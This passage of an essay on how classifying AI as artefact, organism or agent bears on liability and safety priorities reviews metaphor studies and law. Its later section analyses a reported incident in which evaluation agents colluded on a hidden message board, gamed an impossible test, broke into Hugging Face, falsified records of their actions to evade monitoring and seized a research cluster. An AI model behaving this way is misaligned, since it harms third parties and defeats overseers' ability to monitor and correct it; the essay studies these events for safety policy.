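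Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, ran four experiments on how people judge harm from different causes. One comparison used two versions of an oil spill, which Siegrist (2018) describes in slides. The oil either leaked from an oil platform or seeped naturally through cracks in the rock under the sea. Both spills killed more than 1,200 birds, but participants judged the outcome more negatively when people had caused it.

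Participants' feelings about the spill statistically explained the whole difference. In a related comparison, participants judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power despite receiving identical information about their risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin call this a bias, because equally bad outcomes should count equally. That is right for judging how bad it is for 1,200 birds to die. But the cause matters when people are deciding what to do next, because a company can repair a platform, while nobody can seal the seabed.

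The preference for natural causes also extends to people's own injuries. Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, gave 185 people, mostly students, ten pairs of misfortunes. The two events in each pair were equally severe, but one was mainly natural and the other mainly artificial. In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural version. Five of the pairs were:

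| Harm | Natural version | Artificial version | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sunburn | Day at the beach | Tanning bed | 136 | 36 | 13 |
| Broken leg | Hiking | Car accident | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning | Power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heat wave | Carbon monoxide | 79 | 71 | 31 |
| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog | Nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

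Fear does not fully explain these choices. Although 127 people found lightning scarier than the power line, only 28 would rather have had the burns from the power line. A second group of 91 people held the perpetrator more responsible in nine of the ten artificial versions and felt more outrage at seven of them. The preference for natural causes seemed to remain after Rudski and colleagues allowed for these differences, though ten pairs are too few for a strong test. The paired events also differed in ways other than origin. For example, help may reach a car crash sooner than a mountain path, and most people have lived through a heat wave.

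If these results carry over to AI, people may judge a disaster less harshly when told that it came from an evolutionary process than when told that a company's machine caused it. But the experiments compared different causes, whereas an AI accident has the same cause whatever anyone calls it. A better test would therefore change only the description.

### Tool or agent

The sale of a portrait made with AI at Christie's prompted a test of this kind. According to MIT Sloan, the portrait was estimated at $10,000 and sold for $432,500. Many people had contributed to it, including machine-learning researchers, but the money went only to the art collective that had selected, printed and marketed it.

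In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues found that people differ in how human-like they consider AI, and that these differences are related to which of the humans involved they hold responsible. Describing the AI as a tool or as an agent changed how human-like people thought it was, which affected the credit that artists and AI practitioners might receive. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in an announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that humanising AI leads to problems in assigning responsibility.

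The experiment is good evidence that a label can affect judgement when the facts stay the same. It is weaker evidence about courts, where each side can challenge the other's description and a judge tells the jury which questions to answer. People may also assign credit for a picture differently from how they assign blame for an injury.

Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue in a 2025 paper on radiology that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" allows responsibility to shift away from doctors, whereas calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the radiologist. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes the paper. Their argument is ethical rather than empirical. Calling AI a "tool" can also place too much responsibility on the doctor. A doctor who relied on Epic's faulty sepsis tool would not have been the only person at fault, or necessarily the main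 one.

### What people compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to describe AI in their own words by completing the sentence "AI is like … because …". Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they would use it. The researchers recruited them through the survey site Prolific, with about 1,000 taking part in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024.

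After discarding unusable answers, including some that looked machine-written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped them by meaning, and the researchers combined these groups into 20 main metaphors. They include:

| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
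| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A child | 4% | Rose |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A plant, ecosystem or other life form | 2% | No clear change |
| An animal | 2% | No clear change |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Only about 4 per cent of the answers compared AI to an animal, plant or other life form, so few people seem to think of AI as part of a natural process. Comparisons with machines and with people were much more common. The survey is weaker evidence of whether people think AI is a separate kind of thing, because someone who thinks AI is unlike anything else would find it hard to complete the sentence.

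To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers replaced the word "AI" with a pronoun and used a language model to estimate which pronoun fitted best:

score = log( P(he or she) / P(it) ),

where P is the probability of the pronoun in that sentence. "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher gives a score above zero, and the researchers counted it as human-like. They measured warmth and competence by how close each metaphor was in meaning to lists of words such as those for friendliness or skill.

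Over the period, human-like metaphors for AI became 34 per cent more common and its average perceived warmth rose by 41 per cent, but its perceived competence fell by 8 per cent. So people did not come to see AI as more human simply because they thought it was getting better at its work.

The metaphors were also linked to trust. Together, age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15 per cent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 per cent. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less, though only 57 people chose the thief.

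Cheng and colleagues warn that their survey cannot establish causation. Someone may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because it has been useful. Each person answered only once, and giving a metaphor first may have influenced their answers about trust. The survey covered only Americans and ended in 2024, before many people had used agents that carry out long tasks.

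### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that metaphors change people's policy preferences comes from a 2011 study by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. They described a city's crime to participants as either a beast or a virus. People who read about a beast were more likely to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like the ones used in public health.

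Even in the original study, a majority of those who read about a virus still preferred law and order, though a smaller one, as Matthijs Maas notes in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues reported four follow-up experiments, some of which included a version of the text without a metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky defended their conclusion with new experiments the following year.

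Calling AI an organism may therefore not make people want it contained, and calling it a tool may not make them relax. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of an AI accident with different labels, and one group no label. They would then ask which specific laws people supported, and ask again weeks later. An effect that disappeared within weeks would matter little in a legislative debate that lasted for years.

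### How metaphors could enter policy

Maas thinks metaphors affect policy at five stages, beginning with invention, long before anyone votes on a law. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than machines that might think. Much of their research went into managing large systems instead. The United States, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think".

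At the second stage, metaphors influence which academics study a technology and which methods they use. At the third, they affect which problems reach politicians. Campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines succeeded partly by describing the injuries vividly, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". The fourth stage is the choice of policies, and the fifth is how legislators and courts apply the law.

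The table applies these stages to two of the 55 analogies that Maas collected:

| Stage | If AI is a product | If AI is an organism |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Developers build systems for a stated job | Developers build systems that adapt to their surroundings |
| Research | Engineers test whether a system meets its specification | Researchers study how behaviour develops, as biologists do with animals |
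| Political agenda | Defects and harm to consumers | Unexpected behaviour and effects on other systems |
| Choice of policy | Safety standards and recalls | Monitoring and limits on spread |
| Courts | Was it defective? | Who was responsible for controlling it? |

The product and organism analogies each leave something out. According to the Institute for Law & AI, product-safety law may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like harms to consumers. An illegal surveillance system, for example, might work exactly as its buyer wanted. The organism analogy can obscure the company's role in deciding what to build. But the Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out that people expect to be able to study an organism, whereas "black box" suggests that nobody can understand the system.

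A metaphor can be wrong if it includes a false factual claim, although Maas says that metaphors can only be more or less suitable for a purpose. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes measurements of each picture. Whether a program stores copies is a question of fact, and if it doesn't, that part of the collage comparison is false.

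His historical examples also leave the direction of cause uncertain. He thinks that calling the internet a "space" for warfare, alongside land, sea and air, supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But military leaders who already wanted a larger role in cybersecurity had a reason to choose that word. His account is strongest in the courts, where lawyers argue openly about which older thing a new one resembles and the answer has consequences. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and international law treats each of these differently.

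### What official definitions settle

Official definitions mostly treat AI as an artefact. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mainly wealthy countries, and the European Union's AI Act both call an AI system a "machine-based system". An international technical standard uses "engineered system". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 official and policy documents and found that most regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's, which draw heavily on a standard AI textbook. The agreement between these definitions is therefore less impressive than it would be if they had been written independently.

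The definitions have also changed with the technology. Early ones rested on the implicit assumption that a system would do what its makers had designed it to do. By 2022, some definitions of general-purpose AI included tasks that nobody had intentionally trained the system to do. The AI Act allows for systems that adapt after deployment.

For high-risk uses, the Act relies heavily on the idea that an artefact has a purpose. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* explains, a provider must state what the system is for, show that it meets the requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a system to prioritise emergency patients. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, and the hospital's engineers also modify it. The provider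 insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

Establishing that the system is an artefact could not resolve that dispute, because both sides already agree that it is one. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

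In practice, the line between a model and the system around it can matter more than the line between natural and artificial. The system includes the model and everything else needed to use it, such as instructions, filters and a screen to type into. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model, because the developers' additions had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI told users more about what it was doing. This changed the service, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

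### One injury under three kinds of law

Suppose a care company uses an AI agent to manage the homes of older customers and tells it to keep each energy bill below a monthly limit. During a cold spell, the agent turns off one customer's heating at night to stay within the limit. The customer goes to hospital with hypothermia and incurs €40,000 in medical and other expenses. Nobody told the agent to turn off the heating, and the developer had not tested it in such cold weather.

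Writers on AI law have compared AI to products, animals and persons. Under general legal rules, which vary from country to country, the comparison affects whom the customer can sue:

| If the law treats the agent as | Who is liable | What the customer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The manufacturer | That a defect caused the injury |
| A wild animal | The care company, as its keeper | That the agent caused the injury |
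| A domestic animal | The care company, if it had reason to know of the danger | That the agent had a dangerous tendency and the company had reason to know |
| A person | The agent, and perhaps the care company as its employer | That the agent acted wrongly, for example by being careless |

The European Union has chosen the first approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and will apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The customer would not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to learn after sale. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely.

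The directive also allows a defence, which individual countries can restrict: a developer may avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The argument over whether developers grow AI or design it therefore matters legally, because a developer might say that the agent's habit emerged in training and that no existing method could have found it. Here, the defence would probably fail, because running the agent in a simulated cold week would have revealed the problem. It might succeed for a fault that appeared only in a rare combination of circumstances, although such faults are among those that people most fear from AI.

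An American court has moved in the same direction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot application after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the application as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling decided only that the case could continue, and the parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

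Another dispute about chatbots is whether Section 230 of a 1996 American law protects their developers. The section shields online services from liability for content that other people create. A developer may have some of this protection if its chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable for what the chatbot writes if it creates content of its own. Calling AI an artefact does not settle this question either, because a search engine and a program that writes are both artefacts.

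Comparing AI to an animal would move responsibility from its maker to its keeper. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if they kept it securely. Under the traditional rule for dogs, an owner who has not been careless is liable only if they already had reason to know that the particular dog was dangerous, although many American states now have stricter laws on bites. The care company would therefore want a court to compare its agent to a dog, while the customer would want it compared to a tiger. Their dispute would be a legal version of the disagreement over whether AI is more like a domesticated animal or one that has gone feral.

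The comparison with dogs is awkward because AI agents can be copied. An owner learns little about their own dog when a different dog bites someone in another city. But if another copy of the same agent had turned off someone's heating the week before, the care company would have good reason to expect trouble from its own copy. An AI law modelled on the law for animals would need a rule for warnings that apply to every copy.

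A rule based on animal law would also need to settle the developer's liability. A breeder who sells a dog does not usually pay for its later bites unless the breeder was careless or hid something. Applying this to AI would give the care company a strong reason to supervise its agents, but would put less pressure on the developer, which can retrain the model. Product law has the opposite weakness if it makes the developer pay for harm that a buyer could easily have prevented. Legislators can avoid choosing between the two by making each party responsible for what it controls, but this works only if victims can find out who controlled what.

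The law could also treat the agent as a person, as it already treats companies, which can own property and sue or be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. But an agent with no money could not pay the customer €40,000. A government could require every electronic person to carry insurance, but it could just as easily require the care company to insure its agents without making them persons.

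If a court treated the agent as an employee, the care company might have to pay anyway, since employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If personhood instead worked like a company's limited liability, it could shield the people behind the agent. The label alone does not determine which would happen.

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law lists AI alongside bodies of water, plants, the weather and non-human animals, so it does not distinguish artefacts from nature for this purpose. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare that AI systems are not sentient, meaning that they cannot feel. Such a declaration would not make it true that they cannot feel, although a legislature can decide legal questions such as whether an AI system may own property.

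Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood also leave open how people should treat them. Many countries forbid cruelty to dogs without making them legal persons. If AI systems turned out to have interests, legislators could protect them similarly and still make the care company or the developer pay for the customer's injury.

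## Whether the classification should change safety priorities

Developers and governments have to choose which dangers to spend money and staff on before anyone is injured, whereas courts can decide who pays afterwards. Some people think developers and governments can make this choice without deciding whether AI is natural, artefactual or something else. Others think the classification influences the choice even when nobody mentions it.

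### Properties or categories

The argument for ignoring the category starts from what makes a system dangerous. Suppose a laboratory knows what an AI agent can do, how long it acts without a person's approval, how easily it or its methods spread, how well people can see what it is doing, and how much they depend on it. Two agents that match in all these respects need the same precautions, even if one person calls them tools and another calls them organisms. In terms of probability, the claim is that

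P(harm | properties, category) = P(harm | properties).

In other words, someone who already knows the properties learns nothing more about the danger from the category.

The main objection is that nobody knows all the properties of a new system, so people fall back on what they expect of that kind of thing. Suppose, as an invented example, that two reviewers are worried that an agent may have a habit of leaving its assigned task when it gets stuck. One thinks of it as a tool and puts the chance at 2 per cent. The other thinks of it as more like an animal and says 30 per cent. The agent then completes 50 test tasks without trouble. Each reviewer should now put the chance at

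*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*),

where *p* is the reviewer's first estimate and *m* is the chance that 50 tests would miss the habit if the agent had it. If the habit would appear in one task in ten, *m* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The estimates fall to about 0.01 and 0.2 per cent, and both reviewers would probably approve the agent. But if the habit would appear in only one task in a thousand, *m* is about 95 per cent. The estimates hardly move, to 1.9 and 29 per cent, and the reviewers disagree almost as much as before. So the category matters little when tests are good, and a great deal when the fault is rare.

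How people classify AI can also affect which tests they think to run. In the Institute for Law & AI's survey of analogies, people who call AI a tool tend to emphasise reliability, those who call it an evolutionary process tend to emphasise unpredictable results and "perverse" solutions, and those who call it an agent tend to emphasise incentives and harmful interactions between agents. Only people who regard AI as a possible moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, have much reason to ask about its welfare.

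Classifying AI as natural or artefactual might also affect who has to prove that a system is safe, but that burden seems to depend more on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily people could reverse it. Companies can sell most kitchen tools without a regulator's approval. Medicines are artefacts too, but their makers generally have to provide evidence of safety before selling them, and many countries require a permit before anyone releases a foreign species.

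Precedents are a more difficult case. In the debate over whether to publish AI models that criminals could misuse, some people appeal to the tradition of open science and others to computer security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders. The Institute for Law & AI thinks both comparisons may mislead, because people can repair a program more easily than the social weaknesses that AI might exploit. A misleading precedent can therefore lead to bad policy. But calling AI an artefact would not settle which side is right, just as it would not settle the dispute over the retrained hospital system.

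### The Hugging Face breach

The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good case for comparing the views because investigators published so much about it. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

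In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave messages for other agents in software they shared. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board and had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had reached each answer. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

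About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's security alarm did not alert it to the agents until 19 July. The same day, the agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

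### A faulty test and a responsible firm

Someone who regards the agents as artefacts would first examine the test and the company that ran it. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had no safe way to give up, and OpenAI found that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

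OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers. When it later tested agents with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial product, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had not been running the monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own results, and it improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. METR could not check them because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the safeguards worked.

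OpenAI also had several warning signs that it missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The staff who dealt with it did not understand the board's significance and accidentally erased it while rebuilding the software, and OpenAI restarted its tests.

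This convincingly explains why OpenAI did not prevent the breach, and the failure to pass on a warning could have happened at a chemical plant. It explains the agents' conduct less completely, because faulty tests are common but do not usually lead hundreds of programs to organise themselves for several days.

### How 700 agents came to join

People who see AI as part of a natural process would ask how the behaviour spread. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon, more than 90 per cent had joined. Some treated the others' conduct as a reason to take part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but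 within six minutes a fellow agent told it to go ahead. It accepted this as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

Methods also spread. Several agents separately discovered how to falsify the record of their own actions. At least three early versions did not spread, but one that came with code and instructions did. Other agents tested and improved it, and about 7 per cent of the agents in METR's records eventually used such a method. This resembles selection in that the methods varied and one may have spread further because it was easier to copy, though METR is not sure why the earlier versions failed. Any selection on the board acted on the agents' methods, since the agents themselves did not reproduce.

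Training may have mattered more. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. It also found that the training had reinforced the cheating. It believes the communication began because it had trained agents to work in teams on other tasks. A developer can change what it rewards, so this explanation also fits the artefact view.

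Hendrycks predicted that AI systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out, and some of these agents did. A few gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, which does not fit his emphasis on selfishness very well. However, nearly all the agents were copies of two models from one company, so a week of cooperation among them is weak evidence about how competing companies' agents would behave.

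### What the agents were pursuing

In late July, Fortune (2026) described the AI as not knowing that it was hacking and "just completing a task". METR's later findings make this hard to accept. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and continued anyway. METR had an AI program classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

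| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or passwords had the kind of instrumental goal that Fourie expects developers will have to manage. The 21 that wanted to help others are harder to explain as tools carrying out assigned tasks. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

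The agents' scruples were also unlike those you would expect from a person. One agent proposed sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to a dataset. Another, which had found the way into Hugging Face's files or soon would, rejected this as "social engineering", meaning tricking people into helping with a breach. The first agent obeyed. In METR's records, only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

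A few agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* refused to take part. In an online discussion of the investigation, a commenter wanted to know the name of one of them so that people could honour it. An engineer would be more interested in why that copy refused when hundreds of others with the same parameters took part. These two reactions would lead to different research.

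Another agent, under pressure to risk its own task for the group, wrote that its "gut" was against doing so, then apparently agreed. People who think AI may have interests would want to know whether such words reflect anything beyond the human writing the agent learned from. The investigation does not answer this question, which was outside the scope of METR's agreement.

### Why people had handed over so much work

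A coevolutionary account would explain how people came to depend on agents they could not supervise. Some of OpenAI's agents ran for days, in numbers too large for any team to watch, and the company had not switched on the programs that might have monitored them. OpenAI could run a very large test cheaply, but it lost track of what was happening in it.

The investigators then faced a similar problem. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing in six days and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They missed data and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one attacker disguised a malicious change as a routine diagnostic test, the analysis did not make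 clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators think careful people with enough time would have made far fewer mistakes, but people could not have read so much in six days.

The remedies may increase this dependence. OpenAI is spending more on AI monitors and eventually wants a fully automatic way to shut down agents in serious cases. It has good reason to, because agents can act much faster than people. But its staff could then lose the skill they need to check the monitors, just as radiologists who rely on AI could lose theirs.

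### Recommendations that agree and compete

Each view suggests a different place to start after the breach:

| View | What to do first | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an artefact | Repair the test, keep safeguards on during testing, and make named staff responsible for warnings | How many faults staff find, and how soon they act on them |
| AI is part of a natural process | Separate agents from one another and stop rewarding behaviour that spreads harmfully | How quickly methods and goals pass between agents |
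| AI is a separate kind of thing | Study what agents pursue, when they refuse, and whether they have interests | Whether motives stay the same in new situations, and any evidence of interests |
| People and AI coevolve | Give agents no more work than people can supervise, and keep people practised at checking it | How many mistakes staff can find without AI |

Every classification gives people a reason to isolate risky tests, monitor them and be able to stop them. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training would correct a fault in a product, slow the spread of bad behaviour and change what the agents pursue.

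All the views also support independent investigations, since applying any of them requires facts that only the developer has. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for inquiries that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. These could take weeks or months and would need much greater access. Some commenters want investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Such investigators would need access to the evidence but could work without first settling how to classify AI.

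The recommendations to build stronger barriers and to change how models behave compete when they require the same staff or computers. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the breach, and says the work significantly delayed its research. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary engineering might put most of the money into barriers, while someone who expects selection to favour whatever gets past them would want more spent on changing what developers reward.

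A company must also choose between automated and human checking. AI can monitor far more agents, but under the coevolution view, people should still do some of the checking, even if they read more slowly. Limiting the number of agents would make supervision easier but would also give the company fewer test results.

Another conflict concerns the experimental model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could no longer use it. This reduced the risk of another attack, but it also prevented METR from asking the model questions or running new experiments on it. Storing the model instead of deleting it also suits people who think it might have interests, because they could reconsider its treatment later.

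### What developers do in practice

Developers' safety frameworks mostly support the argument that priorities should depend on a system's properties. They require stricter precautions when a model's capabilities pass set thresholds, which developers can apply without deciding whether the model is a tool or an organism. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

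OpenAI's new monitoring rules work in the same way. The company now requires monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all other tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof, since activity previously continued until someone showed that it was dangerous. OpenAI made the change in response to its agents' behaviour, without deciding how to classify them.

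Capability is only one of the relevant properties, however. The experimental model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but unusually persistent, and it drove most of the attack. This is a reason to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, although a fair comparison of the two models' behaviour would require knowing how many agents of each OpenAI launched. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) measures such tendencies by grading incidents on how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection.

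The choice of thresholds also reflects a view of what AI is. People already associate cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons with human attackers, who might use AI as a tool. Someone who thought about AI in terms of evolution might also have listed an agent's readiness to adopt other agents' goals. OpenAI began training against this weakness after the breach, so developers can add a property without changing their minds about what AI is. But they may notice it only after an accident if nobody's view of AI leads them to look for it earlier.

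Research on the welfare of AI models is better evidence for the argument that categories matter. Anthropic announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025, and later that year gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. These steps would make little sense for a mere tool. A defender of the properties argument can correctly reply that the ability to suffer is one more property, but there is no accepted test for it in AI. Whether people think the question deserves funding therefore depends on roughly the expectations they started with.

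The existence of this research does not show that the spending is justified. Anthropic could be wrong about what its models might be, but letting a model end a conversation has very little downside. The classification would matter much more if protecting a model's possible interests meant monitoring it less closely or making it harder to switch off.

### Which priorities change

The category should make little difference to the most urgent precautions. A developer whose agents can break into another company's systems needs secure tests, working monitors, staff who act on warnings and outside investigators, however it classifies the agents. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the breach was a major warning and might be the last one people get. If that is even possible, delaying these measures until philosophers agree on a classification would be a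 mistake.

The classification affects how the rest of the budget should be divided more. Funding for welfare research changes most, because on the strict tool view it should receive almost nothing. Funding for research on populations of agents and on preserving human skills changes less, because better measurements could persuade people who began with different views to agree.

An experiment could help OpenAI choose between separating agents and retraining them. The company could give secure copies of the same impossible tasks to agents working alone and to agents sharing a message board, with no route to real companies' systems. If the isolated agents rarely exceeded their limits, keeping agents apart would deserve more of the money. If they exceeded them as often as the agents sharing a board, OpenAI would need to change the training first.
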